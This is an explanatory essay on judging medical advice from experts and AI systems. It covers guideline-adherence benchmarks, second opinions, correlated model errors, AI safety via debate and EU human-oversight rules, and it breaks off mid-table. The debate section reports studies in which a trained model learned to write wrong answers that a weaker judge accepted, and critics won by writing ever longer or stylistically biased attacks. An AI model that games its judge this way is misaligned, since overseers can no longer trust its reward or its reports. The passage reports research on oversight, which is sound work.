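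The dispute over American vaccine recommendations is harder for laypeople, because the rival bodies question each other's fitness to judge. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had long issued a vaccination schedule on the advice of an expert committee, and paediatricians largely endorsed it. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee, citing conflicts of interest, and appointed new ones, including some known critics of vaccines. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus, leaving the decision to parents and doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend it for every newborn. Kennedy accused the Academy of being too close to vaccine manufacturers, which give it money. The Academy and other medical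 societies challenged his changes to vaccine policy in court.

A parent now faces Goldman's problem of choosing between experts, except that the experts are institutions rather than individuals. She can't appraise the studies of hepatitis B, but she can ask whether each body published a systematic review before it voted, who chose its members, whether a politician can remove them, and whether the recommendation changed because of new evidence or because of new members.

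On these questions the Academy has the better case. It kept to advice that had been standard for about two decades, while the committee reversed that advice within months of a wholesale change in membership. This is evidence about procedure, and Levy would no doubt point out that a body could learn to imitate good procedure. Investigating procedure also takes time and some confidence. A parent who used to rely on one schedule now has to decide which body to trust, a task the guideline should spare her.

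### Checking an AI system against a guideline

A guideline lets the doctor question the AI system's advice without checking its reasoning. The system recommends withholding the blood thinner. If the woman has two points, the European guideline recommends giving it, so the doctor knows that the system's advice needs explaining. If the system cites her falls, he can turn to the 2020 edition of the guideline, where the panel wrote that a higher risk of falls does not outweigh the benefits of the drug. He then has a specific reason to doubt the advice, from people who had reviewed the evidence.

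Hospitals could automate part of this check. In *Enhancing Predictive Modeling for Respiratory Support with LLM-Driven Guideline Adherence*, a predictive model recommends one of two kinds of breathing support. A language model compares that recommendation with the guidelines, makes its own recommendation and cites the passages it relies on. Doctors can look up a cited passage much faster than they can examine the predictive model.

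A language model that does the comparing has to apply guidelines correctly, and tests suggest that this is far from certain.

| Test | What it involved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 continued a medical conversation without the guideline text | They followed 22% to 63% of the recommendations |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 models received the full guideline with each case | The best reached the right decision in 76% of cases from a written summary, and 45% when they had to question the patient |
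| Bergamaschi and colleagues | Nine primary care doctors planned treatment in 200 cases | Their plans fully followed the guidance in 50.5% of cases alone and 70.0% with AI advice |

Tan and colleagues found that models often recognised a recommendation when it appeared in a conversation, but even the best model named the correct guideline less than 30% of the time. An AI system's claim to be following a particular guideline is therefore worth little until someone looks the guideline up. The models also did slightly worse on recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause death or serious harm.

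Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, also compared each model's steps with the guideline's. GPT-5.4 followed the prescribed steps most closely when it worked from a summary, but it reached the right decision in only 63% of cases. The model with the most right decisions followed the steps less closely. Even when a system's conclusion agrees with the guideline, a doctor can't assume that the system considered what the guideline requires.

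These percentages are rough. Language models wrote the cases and graded most of the answers, with doctors or other people checking samples. One grader in the study by Tan and colleagues gave credit for a vague mention of "immunotherapy" when the guideline recommended a specific drug. Some of the models are old, and newer ones may do considerably better.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, mainly because the AI advice reminded doctors of things they had left out. Most of the team worked at Google and tested Google's models, so an independent replication would be valuable. The study also shows why a guideline's date matters, since letting the models search the web raised adherence to recently updated guidance by 4.6 percentage points.

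A system that learned from old guidelines can give outdated advice with a convincing argument. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a system may cite evidence that was good under the earlier standard, which makes the mistake harder to notice. For example, a 2025 revision of an American guideline added that immediate treatment may be best for some aggressive thyroid cancers. Doctors following the 2024 version might have waited for a scan. A doctor who compares the system's advice with the current text will catch the outdated advice, but may miss it by asking the system whether its advice follows the guideline.

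The more basic limitation is that doctors can be right to depart from a guideline. Bergamaschi and colleagues built their cases from published guidance, so any plan that departed from it lost marks, though they acknowledge that doctors often have sound reasons to depart. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used real cases in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*. They gave three language models the guidelines on liver cancer and the records of 13,614 Korean patients. The models' choices matched the treatment that patients had actually received in only 27% to 33% of cases.

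Among patients with early cancer, those whose treatment matched ChatGPT's choice had a death rate about 26% lower than the others, after adjustment for recorded differences. Among patients with advanced cancer, the rate was 65% higher for those whose treatment matched. Doctors had often given patients with advanced cancer and healthy livers local treatment, although the guidelines recommended drugs that act on the whole body. These departures may have been good decisions, or the patients may have been stronger in ways that the registry did not record. In early cancer, doctors avoided curative treatments if the liver was weak, so patients whose treatment did not match may have been sicker to begin with. The study can't show who was right, and disagreement with a guideline alone is even weaker evidence.

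In a hypothetical hospital, the guideline recommends the right treatment for 850 of 1,000 patients. An AI system departs from it for 150 patients, correctly for 90 and mistakenly for 60. If the doctors reject every departure, 850 patients get the right treatment, as they would without the system. If they accept every departure, 880 do. If they review each departure and judge it correctly 80% of the time, 910 do. Comparing the system's recommendations with the guideline leaves the doctors 150 to review instead of 1,000, but the gain from 880 to 910 depends on their ability to tell good reasons from bad ones.

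The check does not flag the remaining 60 patients, because in their cases the system follows the guideline when it shouldn't. In 2010, a system that recommended beta-blockers before surgery would have passed every time.

A hospital can make the reviews easier by holding the AI system to the standard that Dutch tribunals apply to doctors. Whenever the system departs from a guideline, it would have to identify the recommendation and the fact about the patient that justifies an exception. The doctor could then check that fact against the patient's record, and easily reject a departure if the system gave no such fact.

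Hospitals should also measure harm separately from disagreement, because a small difference in dose may be harmful while an unusual order of treatment may not be. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, two senior specialists rated each AI recommendation both for agreement with the hospital's cancer team and for safety. Better adherence to guidelines may still not make patients healthier. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which an AI system improved doctors' treatment plans in primary care but did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment had failed after 14 days.

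## Second opinions and review by other experts

Another cardiologist can examine the 70-year-old woman whose doctor recommends a blood thinner, read her kidney tests and say whether he would prescribe it too. His opinion answers Walton's question about whether other experts agree about her case. The panel that wrote the European guideline on irregular heartbeats never met her, so the guideline can answer that question only for patients in general.

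Other experts can become involved in a medical decision in four ways. The patient can seek a second opinion. A rule can oblige her doctor to consult an independent colleague before acting. Several specialists can discuss her treatment in a case conference, as many hospitals do with cancer patients. A committee can review the decision afterwards.

| Form | Who starts it | What it can catch | Where it is weak |
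|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The patient | A wrong diagnosis or unneeded treatment, before it does harm | Patients who suspect nothing don't ask |
| Compulsory consultation | The treating doctor, under a rule | The same, in every case the rule covers | The doctor may choose a colleague who thinks alike |
| Case conference | The hospital | Facts that only one specialty would notice | Members may follow the majority |
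| Review after the event | A committee or tribunal | Careless habits, before they affect later patients | It comes too late for this patient |

### What second opinions change

*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of patients who sought a second opinion. The second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases, clarified it in 17% and changed it in 13% to 15%. Treatment advice can change more often than the diagnosis. In one lung cancer study, the two opinions differed on the diagnosis in 9% of cases, on the stage in 13% and on treatment in 37%.

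Greenfield and colleagues also write that discrepancies could have had a major effect on patients in up to 58% of cases. That figure is the share of discrepancies in the lung cancer study that were this serious (53 of 91), rather than the share of patients. Judging by the percentages, the study covered about 190 patients, so at most 28% of them had a serious discrepancy.

*Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* cites studies in which the share of patients who received a new diagnosis ranged from 2% to 60%, and the share whose treatment changed ranged from 20% to 60%. In general internal medicine, only about 10% received a new diagnosis. Much of this variation is presumably due to differences in which patients seek second opinions. Patients mostly seek one when the first doctor found no explanation or the treatment isn't working, so the woman can't use these figures to estimate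 the chance that her own doctor is wrong.

A changed diagnosis is not necessarily better. If two equally good doctors disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time. None of the 33 studies had a control group or looked for unintended consequences. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* lists delayed treatment and confusion among possible drawbacks.

Patients tend to side with the second doctor. In an Israeli survey that Greenfield and colleagues cite, 91% of those who had sought a second opinion preferred it to the first. In another study, patients often said the second doctor listened more or was friendlier, but these qualities are weak evidence that the doctor is right. Better-educated and richer patients seek second opinions more often, so this safeguard is less likely to reach the people who may find it hardest to question a doctor.

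Second opinions can improve advice even for patients who never seek one, if doctors behave better knowing that patients might. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, tested this in a laboratory market where experts could profit from overtreatment. Letting customers pay for a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment. At a lower price, customers sought many more opinions, but overtreatment fell no further. Perhaps the risk of losing a customer had already deterred every expert it could. The savings from less overtreatment exceeded what customers spent on searching only when the price was low.

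### The Dutch euthanasia procedure

A patient who trusts her doctor has little reason to ask anyone else, so the law sometimes makes consultation compulsory. Dutch euthanasia law is an unusually complete example, because it requires an independent doctor beforehand and a committee afterwards. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, explains that ending a patient's life at her request is still a crime there. A doctor escapes punishment if he reports what he did and meets six criteria:

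- He is satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered.
- He is satisfied that the patient's suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement.
- He has informed her about her situation and prognosis.
- He and the patient have concluded that there is no reasonable alternative.
- He has consulted at least one other independent doctor, who has seen the patient and given a written opinion on the points above.
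- He has carried out the procedure with due medical care.

The fifth criterion requires the doctor to get a consultant's opinion but doesn't require the consultant to agree. According to RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the regional committees that review these cases, the consultant is almost always a doctor specially trained for the role. The committees also want the consultant to speak with the patient alone for at least part of the visit. A patient who has changed her mind may find it hard to say so in front of the doctor who has agreed to help her.

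Each committee consists of a lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor. Its file contains mainly the reports of the treating doctor and the consultant, along with parts of the medical record and any written request. The committees received 10,341 cases in 2025. Their staff initially classified about 95% as raising no questions, and a full committee judged these online, moving 65 of them to a meeting. If a committee is inclined to find against a doctor, it always hears him first and shows its draft to the members of all the other committees. In the 2025 cases, the committees found that seven doctors had not met the criteria.

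Three of the six criteria are questions of fact, which the committees decide themselves: whether the doctor informed the patient, consulted a colleague and carried out the procedure properly. For the other three, the voluntary request, the suffering and the lack of alternatives, the committees ask only whether the doctor could reasonably have reached his conviction, given how he investigated and explained it. This leaves him some discretion, as the Bolam test does, but the committees look at his own reasoning instead of asking what responsible colleagues would have done.

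Most findings against doctors concern procedure. Of the seven in 2025, five were about how the doctor carried out the euthanasia and two were about consultation. In one of those two, the doctor was present while the consultant saw the patient. Miller and Kim (2017), in *Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide not meeting due care criteria in the Netherlands*, found a similar emphasis in cases that committees had faulted between 2012 and 2016. Reviewers can establish from a file who was in the room, but not how much the patient suffered, and they can't ask the patient, who has died by the time they review the case.

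Seven findings in 10,341 cases is about one in 1,500. The rate may be low because doctors are very careful, knowing that a committee will examine every case they report. Frequent checks deterred most cheating in the laboratory study by Angerer and colleagues. But committees that rely on documents from the doctors involved may also miss mistakes. The annual report doesn't count the requests that doctors refused, so it can't show how often a consultant's doubts prevented a euthanasia.

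The committees also publish guidance that doctors can consult beforehand, so they can correct their practice without waiting for a finding against them. RTE's *Euthanasia Code 2022* explains how the committees interpret the criteria, and RTE's *Exercising due medical care* names the professional guideline the committees use to assess the procedure itself.

Even careful reviewers can disagree about the same facts. In 2016 a Dutch geriatrician ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, relying on a written directive. The patient had changed its wording a year earlier to ask for euthanasia "when I consider the time right", but by the time of her death she could no longer make that decision. The geriatrician had consulted two independent doctors. The review committee accepted this consultation but found the directive too unclear and criticised how the geriatrician carried out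 the procedure. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning, and a criminal court cleared her. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the criminal court's judgment and quashed the warning. Much of the dispute was about what the directive and the law meant, which more medical opinions could not have settled.

### Why agreement can mislead

If two doctors recommend the blood thinner, the woman will naturally feel safer than if only one does. How much safer she is depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes, a tendency called correlated error. Let *p* be the chance that each doctor is wrong, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if the doctors always err together. The chance that both are wrong is

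*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that two independent doctors are both wrong. The second is the covariance of their errors, which is how much more often they are both wrong than independent doctors would be. The results below are for two doctors who are each wrong about 10% of patients and choose between two options.

| | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.5) | Identical errors (*r* = 1) |
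|---|---|---|---|
| Both doctors are wrong | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| The doctors agree | 82% | 91% | 100% |
| They are wrong, if they agree | 1.2% | 6.0% | 10% |

Doctors whose judgments are correlated agree more often than independent doctors, which makes them look more reliable, but when they agree they are about five times as likely to be wrong. The patient sees only the agreement, so Goldman's condition that experts be at least partly independent matters a good deal in practice.

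Deference is one source of correlation. If the second doctor repeats the first one's conclusion half the time and otherwise judges independently, *r* is 0.5. He may do this without noticing, because the referral letter includes his colleague's opinion. Shared training has a similar effect. Doctors who had learned from the same unsound guideline on beta-blockers would have made the same mistake even if they had never met.

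Errors also correlate because some patients are harder to treat than others, which makes a second opinion least reliable for the patients who most need one. If doctors are wrong about 5% of the easy cases, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 30% of the hard ones, each doctor is wrong 10% of the time overall. Two doctors who judge each case independently will then both be wrong in 2% of cases, instead of the 1% expected if all cases were equally hard, and most of these will be hard cases.

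A hospital can make a second doctor less likely to defer to the first by sending him the test results without the first doctor's conclusion. But he can't find a flaw in reasoning he hasn't seen, so he should probably write down his own view and then read his colleague's reasons. A doctor from another specialty, or a pharmacist, may also make different mistakes from the first doctor.

It makes sense to take the same precaution in case conferences and record each member's view before anyone speaks. In an experiment reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), laypeople read arguments for and against little-known scientific claims and chose a side. Those who then discussed their choices in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining people's separate answers, with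 more weight for confident ones, gave the right answer 65.3% of the time. Specialists bring different knowledge to a meeting, so they may gain more from discussion than these volunteers did, but they lose nothing by recording their views first.

### When the experts disagree

A patient who receives conflicting advice can start by asking what the doctors disagree about. Three kinds of disagreement call for different responses:

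- **A fact about her.** One doctor may not know that she fell twice last winter. She can correct this herself and ask whether it changes his advice.
- **A prediction.** The doctors may expect different numbers of strokes or bleeds. She can ask each to respond to the other's evidence, preferably in writing, and take both answers to a third doctor.
- **A value judgment.** The doctors may agree on the risks but differ on how much worse a stroke is than a bleed. Here she should decide by her own preferences, and a further medical opinion adds little.

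A third opinion can be useful when the disagreement is about a prediction. If two doctors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, and an independent third doctor who is right 90% of the time will side with the correct one 90% of the time. This works only if the patient decides beforehand to stop at three. Someone who keeps asking until she hears what she wants can find support for almost anything. If nine in ten doctors would recommend an operation, a patient who consults five doctors independently has a 41% chance of finding at least one who advises against it.

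### When AI systems make the same mistakes

The doctor whose AI system recommends withholding the blood thinner could ask a second system, which takes seconds and costs almost nothing. But AI systems from different companies often fail on the same cases.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. A hospital that buys two of the best systems from rival developers may therefore get less variety than it hoped for.

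*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a layperson doesn't know which model to believe each time.

These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer once both have failed, whereas *r* depends on how often they fail on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring *r*. It compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The formula above applies to answers that are simply right or wrong, so we can't use these correlations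 in it directly, but they suggest that a second model adds much less than a second person.

A hospital that uses one AI system to check another has a related problem, since both may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. If both systems wrongly treat a patient's falls as ruling out a blood thinner, the second will approve the first's recommendation to withhold it.

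Discussion between AI systems can make their answers less accurate. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, panels of three copies of one model discussed scientific claims after the researchers told some copies to start from a false belief. When the panel had to reach a consensus, members in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and members in the majority only 5%. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. But the researchers had also given these judges different personalities, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

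A second AI system is still useful when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them must be wrong and the doctor can see which cases to examine. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since the systems usually make the same mistakes. For independent confirmation, the doctor would do better to use a different kind of check, such as a guideline or a colleague. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists still read every scan, which kept some variety in the checks.

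### How debate is supposed to work

Instead of asking whether two systems agree, a hospital could make them disagree on purpose. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It works as follows:

1. Two equally capable models receive the same question and defend opposite answers.
2. They argue over several rounds, and each can attack what the other has said.
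3. A judge who knows less than either model decides which answer is right.
4. If the developer is using the debate for training, the winner receives the reward, so both models learn to win.

The proposal assumes that exposing a lie is easier than sustaining one, because a single wrong step is enough to refute it. If a model gives a doctor a calculation with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, the doctor can't check them all, but an opposing model can claim that the result is already wrong at step 500. The first model must then defend that half or admit the error. Each exchange halves the part in dispute, so after about ten exchanges the models disagree about a single step, and the doctor has to check only that one.

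*The Oversight Game* (2025) explains a mathematical result that if both sides of a debate argue perfectly, a judge who can carry out only quick checks can answer any question in the class PSPACE, which contains problems that mathematicians believe to be far beyond quick checking. Real models don't argue perfectly, and real judges make mistakes even in quick checks. An honest model may also detect that a long argument is wrong without being able to locate the error, so it can't show the judge a specific faulty step.

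### What debate experiments have found

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy closely resembles the situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, so the comparison applies well to the doctor. In many experiments, however, researchers told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes a single adviser look worse than an ordinary one would.

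In early work from 2022, short debates between people did not help judges answer difficult questions about a text. Debate worked better in experiments in 2023 and 2024, but the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, so part of the benefit may have come from the passages they quoted rather than from their criticism of each other. When another experiment in 2024 gave judges and debaters the same information, debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller and less consistent.

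More recent work has tested harder conditions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about Covid-19, on which many already had firm opinions. Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics their participants knew little about, and balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

Two other studies used a weaker AI system as the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems while another criticised its solutions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding answers that a weaker judge accepted, with or without a critic.

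| Experiment | Judge | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Accuracy fell by 1.3% | Accuracy rose by 6.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51.3% right before, 48.8% after | 41.3% right before, 57.6% after |
| Elasky and colleagues | Weaker AI models | Used as the baseline | 7 to 16 points better in three pairings of models, no better in two |
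| Kenton and colleagues | One weaker AI model | Trained model solved at most 72.6% of problems | Trained model solved at most 74.7% |

The results for human judges are encouraging but modest. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judges who read debates had more room to improve because they started well below the others, and their score of 57.6% was not far above chance. However, they were right more often when they were confident. Of the judgments they held with at least 85% confidence after the debate, 75% were correct, though only about a quarter of their judgments were that confident.

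Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they used AI models to judge debates. Among judges with no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 probably knew many of the facts already.

Kenton and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and tested Google's models, considered the gain in accuracy less important than its stability. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. This matters for tasks where nobody knows the right answers, because developers could not tell when to stop training.

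### Where debate fails

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism instead of verifying it. In effect, the judge accepted an argument from expert opinion without asking the critical questions. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible for people as well.

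The same experiments suggest that a hospital may not need a full debate. A single independent criticism produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the judge. For programming problems, the critic could supply a specific input on which the proposed solution failed, and the judge could work through it. Many medical questions can't be checked this way. If one model predicts that the drug will cause two bleeds for every stroke it prevents and the other predicts one, the doctor can't tell which is right by examining the two predictions.

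Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side to be wordier, use more jargon, commit logical fallacies or return to an early piece of information. The rewriting shifted judgments by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less vulnerable. But rewarding a model for winning can encourage such tricks. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, until the researchers limited the attacks to 150 words or fewer. The limit also kept critics from explaining complicated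 errors.

None of these experiments involved a doctor deciding how to treat a patient. For the woman with the irregular heartbeat, the most helpful criticism would give her doctor something he could look up, such as the guideline's passage on falls. But both systems work from the same medical record, which doesn't show why she fell or how much she minds a stroke compared with a bleed, so he would have to ask her.

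## Human reviewers who cannot verify an AI system's reasoning

An AI critic may point the woman's doctor to the right passage in a guideline, but he still has to decide whether she takes the blood thinner. Lawmakers and developers often rely on this kind of human decision as a safeguard. Human oversight means a person's power and duty to monitor an AI system and to correct, override or stop it. The doctor has that power, but he can't follow how the system got from her record to its advice to withhold the drug. He can therefore protect her only if he can recognise bad advice in some other way.

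### What European law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts some of its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for assessing credit or helping the police, and AI in many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

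- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The organisation that uses the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

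The doctor could meet all these requirements and still have no idea whether the system is right about the woman. He may know that its developer tested it mainly on patients who had not fallen, understand that its output means "withhold", and be free to prescribe the drug anyway. Interpreting an output correctly is much easier than judging whether it is correct. The act's choice is defensible because a stricter requirement would rule out useful systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, but that choice makes compliance with Article 14 weak evidence that a reviewer catches mistakes.

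The act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is a sensible use of reviewers because people can compare two photographs without knowing how the software matched them. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under European or national law, although a false match could do a great deal of harm in those areas.

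These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the act lists, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by safety legislation, including medical devices. The system advising the woman's doctor would probably belong to the second group.

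Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A developer that has sold one unit by then may keep selling the same design, so a hospital could buy an exempt system in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A developer that updates its software often will probably lose the exemption before long, which gives it a reason to describe each update as minor.

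### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues proposed that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | The doctor who cannot follow the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The means to intervene and reduce the risk | Holds, because he writes the prescription |
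| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise risks and reduce them | Mostly fails, because he can spot a wrong kidney test but not a wrong inference from a correct one |
| Self-control | Command of his own actions, which a tired or drunk person lacks | Holds, unless he is exhausted |
| Fitting intentions | The motivation to do the job properly | Holds at first, but may weaken if checking seems pointless |

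Taken literally, this account seems too strict. It implies that the doctor's oversight is ineffective because one of the four conditions fails, but a doctor who notices that the system used another patient's kidney test has prevented a mistake, even if he would have missed a subtler one. It is more useful to ask which errors a reviewer can recognise.

Poor epistemic access can also reduce a reviewer's motivation. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded students' answers. The experts had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake they expected from the system, or making sure that borderline answers received fair marks. The workshops explored how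 people experience oversight, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and system together do better than either would alone, because the person relies on good outputs and rejects bad ones.

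Handover doesn't require the doctor to follow the system's reasoning, provided he has some signal that the system has reached its limits. He can also detect errors that conflict with facts he knows. Synergy is much harder because he needs to know when the system's judgment is better than his own, and he can't check its reasoning, which would be the obvious way to find out.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report provides real-time oversight. A developer who watches for falling accuracy across many cases provides systemic oversight, and a hospital's compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. People in the second and third layers can compare outputs with results in thousands of cases without following the reasoning in any of them. They can therefore find errors that are invisible in a single case, though usually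 too late for the first patients affected. Gaube and colleagues say that an organisation must explicitly assign people to these roles and train them.

### When the advice is wrong

Radiologists often accept a wrong suggestion even when the evidence against it is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

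| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but when a suggestion was wrong, they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of it reflects the help radiologists got from right ones. The experiment also used simulated advice that was wrong in 30% of the later cases. A real product would make fewer mistakes, which might make radiologists either more or less careful.

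Comparing doctors who receive inaccurate AI advice with doctors who receive none better isolates the harm. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians. Inaccurate AI predictions reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points among the 181 who had never used a decision support tool, and by 9 points among the 78 who had.

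The researchers then had the system withhold predictions that were likely to be wrong. The clinicians who had used such tools recovered all 9 points they had lost. The others recovered only 3 of their 12, and they missed conditions 13 points more often than clinicians without AI. Perhaps they took a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that experience with such tools caused the difference.

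People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave participants advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. A hospital that warns doctors only about AI may therefore leave them unprepared for wrong advice from colleagues.

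According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. A doctor advising on a blood thinner may therefore defer more than a radiologist, who can look at the scan. The same article describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, a figure that presumably refers to odds, while incorrect support made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

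Junior doctors gain the most from good AI advice, but they are also the most vulnerable to bad advice, which makes them the least suited to oversee the system. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and having the model reason longer did not restore it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites an older finding that less experienced doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed.

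These experiments tested health professionals, so they give only a rough idea of how an official deciding benefit claims would respond. An experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data is closer to routine office work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. If an official can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a page to reject it, the software encourages automation bias.

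Reviewers can also fail to use good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A hospital could make this worse by training its doctors only to distrust AI.

### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, each a choice between two treatments. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors, which leaves 150. They also wrongly overturn 4% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which adds 380. The total is now

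150 + 380 = 530

so there are more errors than if nobody had reviewed anything. The reviewers are better than this makes them sound. They are over 17 times as likely to overturn an incorrect output as a correct one, but there are 19 times as many correct ones.

The same reviewers would be valuable with a worse system and harmful with a better one.

| System's errors in 10,000 cases | Errors reviewers miss | Correct outputs they overturn | Errors after review |
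|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 320 | 920 |
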